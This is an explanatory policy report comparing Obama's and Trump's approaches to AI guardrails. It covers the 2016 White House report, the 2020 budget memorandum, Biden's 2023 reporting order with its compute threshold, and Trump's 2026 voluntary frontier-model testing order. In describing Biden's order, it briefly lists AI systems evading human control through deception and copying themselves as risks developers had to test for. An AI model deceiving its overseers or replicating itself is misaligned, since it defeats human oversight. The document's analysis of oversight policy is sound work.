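# AI guardrails under Obama and Trump: what each proposed or rejected, what the rules cover and how they are enforced

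## What a guardrail is and which Obama and Trump positions are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) guardrails are rules, tests, disclosure duties and limits on use meant to keep AI from causing harm. The word "guardrail" has no legal definition in the United States, and politicians apply it to anything from a criminal statute to a company's promise. In September 2026, Barack Obama, president from 2009 to 2017, called for federal AI laws, and Donald Trump, president from 2017 to 2021 and again since January 2025, dismissed the need for new guardrails. However, Obama's White House advised against broad AI regulation in 2016, and Trump has set up voluntary government testing of AI models while opposing general mandatory rules.

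### The exchange of September 2026

In the week before September 13, Obama spoke at a private fundraiser in Manhattan with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. According to Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026), based on a New York Times report, he urged Jeffries to have the party "put together a framework for a very public conversation" about AI if it won the House and made him speaker. He advised 2028 presidential candidates to bring "a very clear plan" on safety and the economy. Obama thought AI could be dangerous without restraints but said he was no "doomer". An Associated Press story, published by Fortune as *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), quotes from the transcript his office released. In it, he lists a plan for safety, a plan for protecting children and an answer to job losses, which are campaign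 topics more than rules a company could follow.

Trump first commented on September 13 at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," Trump said. He then blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" and, as Fortune noted, gave no specifics about possible rules. He cited competition with China as his reason for caution, saying "whoever wins AI wins."

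The next morning he went back on even that, writing on his network Truth Social that AI needs only one control, "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, also quotes a legal claim from the post: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump did not say which laws he meant, but he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. As background, Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes a Pentagon attempt to label the company's models a security risk and a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models. Trump added that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. That same day, Scribner reported, China's Foreign Ministry criticized the calls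 for a slowdown.

Obama's fuller statement, a social media post, also dates from September 14. Welborn (2026), in *Hmmm*, reproduces it from USA Today. Obama asked leaders in Washington for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations that deal with serious safety concerns". He also wanted them to prepare for AI's effects on jobs and children and to spread its benefits widely, and wanted the United States to "take the lead" in setting safety standards for the world. He differs most clearly from Trump on voluntary standards. The Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation* quotes him as saying, "Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough." Trump's administration was then running a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to advanced models for security checks.

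Obama has been a little more specific with smaller audiences. An undated Obama Foundation account, *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, describes two conversations he had with members of the foundation's leadership programs. He asks for "some public regulatory structure" to steer AI and suggests that people working on it organize around job displacement, safeguards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and watermarking tools that distinguish real from fabricated content.

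Trump's tone kept changing through the fall. On September 29, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. He had lunch with several of the industry's leaders that day and said they "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). Two weeks later, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline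 for external auditor*).

Trump's statements about guardrails have changed more in tone than in content over time. He has accepted guardrails when companies adopt them or when the president applies them case by case. He has objected to laws that would bind the whole industry, and has nearly always given China as the reason.

### Scope and enforcement

We can compare a social media post with an executive order only if we ask the same questions about the scope and enforcement of both. Scope means which AI systems, companies, agencies and uses a measure covers. Enforcement means who checks compliance and what penalty or loss follows a failure to comply.

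The Take It Down Act, a narrow statute that Trump signed on May 19, 2025, specifies both what it covers and how it is enforced. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover the companies that build AI models. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, can take action against platforms that leave the images up.

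Obama's post of September 14 is much less definite. He named subjects a law should address and asked Washington to write the proposals, so whoever drafts them would choose which models to cover and which penalties to set. Trump's post is harder to classify. If the president is the guardrail, the rules cover whichever company the president decides to act against, and the president enforces them with whatever existing powers he can find. One advantage is speed, since the administration moved against Anthropic without waiting for Congress. But companies cannot look up the rules in advance, and the rules change with the person in office.

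Most American proposals fall into three kinds: testing, transparency and limits on use. Testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before or after its release. People disagree about which models must be tested, whether the developer or the government runs the tests, and whether a bad result can stop a release. Many proposals apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

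Transparency rules require a company to publish or report its safety procedures or serious incidents, or to disclose that a piece of content came from an AI system. They do not limit what the company can build, and they depend on regulators, customers or journalists to use the information.

Limits on use restrict what people do with an AI system, however capable it is. For example, a rule might forbid a government agency from cutting off someone's benefits based on an AI system's output unless a human reviews the case. The agency could then lawfully use the same model to draft letters but not to decide claims without review. Testing the model for dangerous abilities would not catch this problem, because the harm comes from the agency handing over the decision.

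### What a president can do without Congress

The Constitution makes the president head of the executive branch, so a president can tell federal agencies how to act within existing law. A president's power over private companies has to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that Harry Truman could not seize private steel mills by executive order during the Korean War.

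A president who wants AI companies to submit to a test therefore has three routes, and recent presidents have tried all of them. The first is to use a statute that already grants the power. Joe Biden's 2023 order relied partly on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report to the government. The second is to ask Congress for a new law. The Trump White House published legislative recommendations on AI in March 2026. *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale AI risks, calls them a "Big Tech wish list". The third is to get the companies to agree, as Trump's testing order of June 2026 does.

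The instruments differ in whom they bind and in how easily someone can undo them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by two-thirds votes over a veto | Anyone within its terms, including companies and the president's own agencies | Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it reaches an expiry date |
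| Agency regulation | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it | The companies and people whom that statute lets the agency regulate | The agency replaces it, a court sets it aside, or Congress cancels it by law |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; private companies only where a statute supplies the power | The same or a later president revokes it, or a court blocks it |
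| Budget-office memorandum | The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office | Federal agencies | The office withdraws or replaces it |
| Purchasing condition | A federal agency, often on the president's instructions | Companies that choose to sell to the government | The contract expires or the government changes its terms |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often after talks with the White House | Nobody, as a matter of law | A company stops keeping it |

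A regulation is much harder to undo than an executive order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must generally publish a draft rule, take public comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. Repealing the rule takes the same steps, and a court can reject the repeal if the agency's reasoning is poor. A president can issue or revoke an executive order with one signature. An executive order also cannot override a state's AI law by itself. Overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption, requires a federal statute or a regulation authorized by one.

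The government can set conditions on what it buys without a new law, because it is acting as a customer. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A developer that dislikes such terms can decline the contract and sell the same model to everyone else, so the condition's force depends on how much the developer wants federal business.

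Voluntary commitments have the weakest enforcement. When Biden announced the first large set of them, from seven AI companies, in July 2023, he called them "a promising step" but said that managing AI's risks would also require new laws, regulations and oversight (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The privacy group EPIC pointed out in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement described no method for holding the companies to their word. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that Trump's 2026 accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

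Defenders of voluntary cooperation reply that it encourages innovation and lets oversight change as fast as the technology does. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* presents that argument, then distinguishes review from accountability, a distinction that applies to both presidents' schemes. Officials may learn a lot when a company lets them examine its model, but the company still hasn't shown that it complies with any legal standard or answered to an independent body for failing to. Breaking a promise can have legal consequences in some cases, because the FTC may treat a false public statement as a deceptive business practice, but that depends on how precisely the company worded the promise.

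### What Trump revoked

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, though people often describe him as having scrapped Obama's AI rules. The Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on October 12, 2016. That report made recommendations but imposed no duties on companies, so it left a later president nothing to revoke. Obama called for federal laws in September 2026 as a private citizen, almost ten years after he left office.

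Obama endorsed Biden's order but did not write or sign it, and his support may have added to the confusion. In his response to the order, which appears in Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden’s Executive Order*, he calls for companies, advocacy groups and civil society to join the government in managing AI.

Some of what agencies had done under Biden remained in place after the revocation. Three days later, Trump signed another order directing officials to review agencies' actions under Biden and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered his policy. The budget office did not replace Biden's memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI until April. The US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Newsday noted that Trump took more than 16 months to issue a fuller replacement order of his own.

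A preference for light regulation is also older than either president's AI policy. Thierer (2020), writing from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, traces American AI policy in the Obama and first Trump years to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration and Congress limited the reach of older regulations over the internet. The main federal steps since 2016 are these:

| Date | What happened | Instrument |
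|---|---|---|
| October 12, 2016 | The Obama White House publishes its report on AI | Advisory report |
| February 11, 2019 | Trump tells agencies to promote AI research and use | Executive order |
| November 17, 2020 | Trump's budget office advises agencies on regulating AI in the private sector | Budget-office memorandum |
| July 21, 2023 | Biden announces safety promises from seven companies | Voluntary commitment |
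| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| April 3, 2025 | Trump's budget office replaces Biden's rules on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Budget-office memoranda |
| May 19, 2025 | Trump signs the Take It Down Act | Statute |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump sets neutrality standards for language models that agencies buy | Executive order and purchasing condition |
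| December 11, 2025 | Trump directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | Executive order |
| March 2026 | The White House publishes its recommendations for AI legislation | Proposal to Congress |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump sets up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release | Executive order |
| September 14, 2026 | Obama calls for federal AI laws; Trump writes that a strong president is guardrail enough | Public statements |
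| September 29, 2026 | Trump and AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment |
| December 3, 2026 | The White House announces a December 31 deadline for internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary commitment |

The Take It Down Act is the only statute among these measures, so it is the only one a future president could not undo without Congress or the courts.

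## Relying on existing regulators: the White House policies of 2016 and 2020

Before Biden's order of 2023, the Obama and Trump White Houses both left AI to the agencies that already regulated the products that used it. Aviation officials would handle AI in aircraft, for example, and road-safety officials AI in cars. Neither White House proposed an AI regulator or a general AI law in those years. They differed mainly in how much an agency had to show before it wrote a new rule.

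### The 2016 method

The Obama White House described its approach in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. A subcommittee of officials wrote it after five public workshops and a request for comments. The report's chapter on regulation covers products that contain AI and explains how agencies can decide whether their rules need to change.

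An agency that follows this advice starts by listing the risks that AI adds to a product and those it removes. A self-driving car may fail to recognize an unusual obstacle, but it removes the risk of a driver falling asleep. The agency then checks whether its existing rules cover the added risks, and adapts them if they don't. Federal brake standards assumed a driver with a foot on a pedal, so a car without pedals would need a reworded standard or an exemption. If a change would make compliance expensive or slow down useful products, the agency looks for a cheaper way to get the same protection. The council allowed such savings only "without adversely impacting safety or market fairness".

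The request for comments drew 161 responses. The council reported a general consensus among the commenters that broad regulation of AI was "inadvisable at this time", and that agencies should adapt existing rules as necessary. This is weak evidence of what the wider public wanted, because the commenters chose to take part and the council did not report how many held each view. None of the council's own recommendations contradicts the commenters' view.

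Relying on existing regulators works only if the agencies understand the technology, so the council wanted senior technical experts to take part in regulatory decisions. It suggested finding them through a program of temporary staff exchanges with universities and state governments.

Relying on existing regulators is harder when AI is not part of a regulated product. A general-purpose model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions falls partly under several agencies, but no single agency oversees the whole model. This mattered less in 2016, when most commercial AI was "narrow", meaning that each system did one kind of task, such as recognizing images or translating text.

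### Superintelligence and the search for milestones

The council also considered an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors until machines far exceed human intelligence. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was that experts in the private sector thought general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was decades away. The council also argued that the right policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while funding research on the longer-term ones.

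The claim about policy depends heavily on the claim about timing. A government with decades to prepare can learn from ordinary failures and build up its skills, but if only a few years remain, someone who fears superintelligence may want the government to have the power to delay a model's release, which the safety rules for cars and aircraft do not provide. The evidence on timing was also less settled than the conclusion suggests. The report's cover letter calls human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, but the report cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance at 50 percent or more by 2040. The council described those predictions as highly uncertain.

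As a precaution, it proposed an early-warning system. Recommendation 10 asked the subcommittee to watch for milestones in AI and report regularly to senior officials, and recommendation 11 asked the government to monitor progress abroad. Researchers at the workshops had suggested several signs that general AI might be approaching:

- A system succeeds at broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does.
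- A single method handles jobs that used to need several specialized ones.
- A system transfers what it has learned, so that training in English-to-Spanish translation helps it translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

Language models have since done much of what the last two milestones describe, but the council had specified no response to a milestone beyond reporting it.

In Recommendation 12, the council asked industry to keep the government informed about its progress, including any milestones it expected to reach soon. The council set no reporting schedule and no penalty for failing to report. It did warn that monitoring could become more difficult if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

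### Whom the recommendations address

The report makes 23 recommendations, and 19 of them address the federal government.

| Addressee | Recommendations | What the council wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government as a whole | 3, 8, 11, 13, 20, 21, 23 | Improve agencies' use of AI, automate air traffic management, monitor other countries, fund basic research, cooperate internationally and complete a policy on autonomous weapons |
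| Federal agencies in general | 2, 5, 6, 16, 17, 22 | Release data, involve technical experts in regulation, exchange staff, check AI used in decisions about individuals and plan for AI in cybersecurity |
| White House offices and committees | 4, 10, 14, 15 | Share good practice, track milestones, study the AI workforce and report on automation and jobs |
| Department of Transportation | 7, 9 | Increase the sharing of safety data and keep developing rules for automated vehicles and drones |
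| Industry | 12 | Tell the government about progress in AI |
| Other institutions and professionals | 1, 18, 19 | Look for socially useful applications, teach ethics to AI students and develop AI safety engineering |

None of the 23 recommendations binds a private company, though a few could have affected companies indirectly. Recommendation 17, for example, would have made federal grants for some AI systems depend on evidence that the systems were fair and effective. The Department of Transportation could also turn the recommendations addressed to it into binding rules, because Congress had already given it power to regulate vehicles and aircraft.

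### Drones and self-driving cars

The council's main example of an adapted regulation was the small-drone rule, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). The rule took effect on August 29, 2016, and allowed widespread non-recreational flights for the first time. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds and fly no higher than 400 feet. Its operator needed a certificate and had to keep it in sight, though the agency's *Summary of Small Unmanned Aircraft Rule (Part 107)* (2016) describes an alternative in which a visual observer helps watch the aircraft. The council described the flights as limited to daytime, but the North Dakota Aeronautics Commission's *DOT and FAA Finalize Rules for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* adds that operators could also fly at twilight if the drone had anti-collision lights. Operators could not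 fly over unprotected people who were not involved in the operation.

Each limit reduces a physical risk. The height limit keeps drones below most other aircraft, and the line-of-sight rule lets the operator avoid a collision that the drone's software might not detect. The weight limit and the ban on flying over people reduce the harm if the drone falls. Operators could apply for a waiver to exceed the limits, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *New Rules for Small Unmanned Aircraft Operations*, but those with heavier drones needed a separate exemption. The agency planned to relax the restrictions as it gathered evidence of safe operation, starting with flights over people by very small drones.

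The limits were binding, and an operator who ignored them risked a fine or the loss of the certificate. The limits applied to the flight however much AI the drone contained, so the agency did not have to define AI or inspect software. The agency had not yet announced a clear path to allowing fully autonomous flight.

For self-driving cars, the administration issued mostly advice. Its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, dated September 20, 2016, gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment to work through and offered states a model policy for testing and operating the cars. It also explained how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, could use its existing powers, such as interpreting old standards flexibly, exempting some test vehicles and removing unsafe cars from the road.

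This difference came largely from older law. Commercial drones needed the aviation agency's permission to fly, so the agency could attach conditions. A car maker does not need federal approval for each new model. It certifies that the car meets federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if the car later proves unsafe. The same White House policy of relying on existing regulators therefore produced enforceable limits for drones and voluntary guidance for cars. Under such a policy, the strength of a guardrail depends on powers that Congress granted without the AI system in mind.

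Testing cars was also harder. The council put the death rate on American roads at about one per 100 million vehicle miles. If deaths occur at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* hundred million miles is e⁻ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3. So a company would have to run its cars for about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Near misses and minor crashes would give developers more to learn from. The aviation industry already had ways to share such data, but car makers had no comparable system, so in recommendation 7 the council asked the Department of Transportation to work with them on one.

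Obama raised a different problem in an interview with the magazine *Wired*, where he spoke with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, the interview was published online on October 12, the day the council's report came out. Obama pointed out that a self-driving car might be able to avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its owner. He called this a moral decision and asked who would set the rules for it.

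Futurism's *Obama* quotes him recommending "a relatively light touch" from government on regulation, together with heavy investment in research. As a technology matured, he said, fitting it into existing regulatory structures would become a tougher problem, and government would need to be involved "a little bit more". His call for federal AI laws ten years later is partly consistent with this view, since he had expected the government's role to grow. In later conversations that the Obama Foundation recounted, he gave a further reason for public oversight, which was that private companies control AI, whereas governments had helped to start earlier technologies such as the internet.

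### Trump's first-term policy

In February 2019, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) made American leadership in AI the aim of federal policy. Trump gave five principles:

- drive breakthroughs in AI
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and using AI
- train workers
- build public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy
- open foreign markets while keeping critical technology from rivals

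Most of the order concerns research budgets, government data, computing power and education. Its support for research continued an Obama priority. The council had also asked for more federal research money, and it reported about $1.1 billion in federal spending on unclassified AI work in 2015.

In a short section on regulation, Trump told the Office of Management and Budget to write guidance for agencies within 180 days and to publish a draft for comment first. Agencies with regulatory powers then had 180 days to submit plans for following it. The guidance was due in August 2019, but the office's director, Russell Vought, did not sign the final version until November 17, 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election.

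Memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), covers AI that companies and others develop and use outside the federal government, with a focus on narrow AI. It sets out ten principles. Three concern what AI systems do to people: fairness and non-discrimination, disclosure and transparency, and safety and security. The other seven mostly concern how agencies regulate: public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment, benefits and costs, flexibility, and coordination between agencies.

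Vought wanted agencies to look for reasons not to regulate before they drafted a rule. They were to identify the problem, then consider whether existing federal, state or local rules or private action could deal with it. If a new rule's benefits did not justify its costs, an agency could do nothing or choose a non-regulatory approach, such as publishing guidance, running a pilot program that exempted companies from some rules, or relying on voluntary standards and frameworks. Vought also told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard".

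Vought allowed agencies to rely on disclosure or consumer education for lower-risk AI, but for higher-risk AI he told them to consider the effect on individuals, the need for backup systems, and ways to detect and correct errors. In an appendix, he acknowledged that an AI system pursuing its defined goals might act in ways people had not intended and cause harm.

Outside reactions to the memorandum were mixed. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* calls it "reasoned" and its scope reasonable, but finds "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. The law firm Wiley, in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition to a New Administration*, describes the approach as relatively light but sees hints of more regulation to come.

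### What continued and what changed

| Question | 2016 report | 2019 order and 2020 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates AI products? | Existing agencies | Existing agencies |
| When should an agency write new rules? | When existing rules do not adequately address a risk | When it has decided that federal regulation is necessary |
| What should it compare? | The risks AI adds and the risks it removes | The benefits and costs of using AI and of not using it |
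| When may it accept more risk? | Cost savings must not harm safety or market fairness | When expected benefits exceed expected harm |
| What form should rules take? | Performance targets that change with the evidence | Performance targets, with a preference for voluntary standards |
| What about state rules? | A model policy for self-driving cars that leaves states room to experiment | Agencies may act against burdensome or inconsistent state laws |
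| Does it cover the government's own AI? | Yes | Not in the memorandum |
| What new duties do companies have? | None | None |

Much of the Trump text draws on Obama-era policy. Vought cited Obama's executive orders of 2011 on regulatory review and 2012 on international cooperation. He also referred agencies to a 2010 memorandum on scientific integrity by John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, who later co-signed the cover letter of the 2016 report. Both administrations preferred rules that set a required result and let the company choose the design, but for different reasons. The council expected such rules to allow more uses as evidence of safe operation accumulated, while Vought believed AI would change too fast for detailed technical requirements.

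The clearest change was that the 2020 policy put the burden of proof on agencies that wanted to regulate. The council had told agencies to ask whether their rules needed adapting, and allowed for either answer. Vought told them to consider new regulation only after weighing its effect on innovation and deciding it was necessary. He also cited Trump's 2017 order that agencies identify two rules for repeal for each new one they issued, which made it harder to add rules for AI.

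The two policies also treated safety differently. Suppose an AI system misses 4 cancers in every 100 scans that contain one, where doctors miss 5, but misses more than doctors do among patients with an uncommon condition. Under the council's method, an agency would count both effects and could require better performance for those patients before approval. Under M-21-06, regulations "presumably should permit" an application that lessens risk overall. An agency could still object on the basis of Vought's fairness principle and his instruction to examine changes in the type of error, but it would have to argue against that presumption.

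Supporters of that presumption can point to the patients whom a delay would harm. If the AI system is better on average, each month of extra testing leaves more cancers undetected. But a system that is better on average can still be worse for some group of patients, and an agency that has approved a product may find it hard to withdraw the approval. The disagreement is partly about how large the burdens of regulation are, and settling that requires evidence from outside these two documents.

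Neither text created a new penalty for AI companies. M-21-06 was to be enforced on agencies through the budget office, which reviews important draft regulations and could return one that ignored the memorandum. Vought also addressed the memorandum to independent regulators such as the FTC, but they did not then have to submit their drafts for that review.

### How many agencies complied

Vought's most concrete requirement was that each agency with relevant regulatory powers write a plan by May 17, 2021, four months after Trump left office. The plan had to list the agency's statutory authority over AI, the information it collected, the AI uses it considered most important, the rules that held AI back, and any regulations it was planning. The template had a box for barriers to AI but none for risks that no existing rule covered. Agencies also had to post their plans online. The Department of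 Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), posted in August, is a single sentence stating that the department had "no information in response".

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) examined how far the government had carried out the 2019 order, a December 2020 order on agencies' own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers searched for public evidence that officials had met each requirement and could verify fewer than 40 percent as implemented. Of the 41 agencies they examined for regulatory plans, only five had published one.

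The study could not detect work that agencies had not made public, so the 40 percent figure may understate what they did. Unpublished work is less likely to explain the missing regulatory plans, because Vought had required agencies to publish them. Some agencies may have had no authority over AI to report, but they could have said so, as the Department of Energy did in one sentence.

The change of president probably contributed to the missing plans. Trump's budget office set the deadline, but Biden's had to collect the plans, and Biden left the 2019 order in place without getting them from most agencies. Companies and members of the public could not sue under the order over a missing plan, because it included a standard clause saying it created no right enforceable in court.

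## Government testing of AI models before release

The policies of 2016 and 2020 assigned no official to examine general-purpose AI models before their release. In October 2023, Biden required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025. In June 2026, he invited developers to let officials test the most capable models, though participation is formally voluntary.

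### What developers had to report under Biden

In the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The main duty fell on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, usable in many contexts, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The model also had to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it became good at them.

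Biden's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from using these abilities.

Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- training that was planned or under way, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
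- who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that someone would need to run a copy, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, if a company had run tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the model's use of tools to influence events, or its ability to copy itself, it had to report the results.

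Under a separate requirement, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

Biden's order did not require companies to get a license before releasing a model. It set no minimum test score, and the reporting rule gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or block a release. A company could report that its model was good at finding software flaws and start selling it the same day. Officials might have learned of a dangerous model from the reports, but they would have needed another law to act.

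### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Biden's definition depended on what a model could do, which a developer cannot know for certain before training it, so he used computing power as a stand-in until the commerce secretary set more detailed criteria. The reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

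A common estimate of the computing power used to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take a model with one trillion (10¹²) parameters:

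| Training text | Calculation | Total operations | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and officials can compare the result with the hardware the company owns. The threshold for clusters covered machines in a single data center, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

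The threshold is weak because computing power is only loosely related to danger. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens could be the better of the two at hacking if its developer chose better data or gave it more practice at breaking into systems. A company could avoid reporting by stopping at 16 trillion tokens and lose little. As training methods improve, developers also need fewer operations to produce the same abilities, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to catch. Biden allowed for this by telling the commerce secretary to update the criteria regularly.

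### From the revocation to Claude Mythos

The reporting rule lasted less than 15 months. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan but set no new testing or reporting requirement to replace the old one. The plan came out in July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in it and lists model evaluations among the work agencies have done since.

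Voluntary testing continued because it relied on developers' consent, not on the reporting rule. The US AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, its main task is still to assess advanced models for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks before people adopt them widely.

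In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. Instead, Anthropic gave it to selected organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software under a program called Project Glasswing. A model that can find unknown flaws quickly helps whoever gets it first, so the order of access became a national security question.

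The announcement changed White House policy within weeks. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) was reporting that the White House was "preparing to become a gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models. Obama's advisers had recommended in 2016 that the government watch for AI milestones, but they did not plan what to do when one arrived. In 2026 a company announced one, and officials worked out their response afterward.

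On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Anthropic had already been working with the government on such tests for well over a year. The White House drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days of access to certain models. Trump declined to sign it on May 21 but signed a revised version on June 2.

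### The 2026 testing order

Trump's order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing program for what he called "covered frontier models". It works in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set the level at which a model becomes "covered".
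2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems.

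Trump assigned the determination in the first step to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult several other officials. Read strictly, the sentence in the order that assigns this role covers only the threshold, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets it as also covering the decision on whether a particular model meets that threshold.

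The early access fits the rest of the order, which is mostly about defending computer systems. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. A separate section on prosecuting people who hack with AI applies to users of models and is not part of the testing.

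Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, the program does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. It also gives participants little protection, because it creates no right that a company could enforce in court if it thought the NSA had classified its model wrongly.

Trump's order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. It sets no length for the partner stage, so a company that gives the government access on September 1 and its partners access on October 1 could release the model to the public on October 2 or the following spring. Some press reports have misdescribed the 30 days. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, writes that companies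 have "up to 30 days" to submit models before their public release. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* describes the period correctly.

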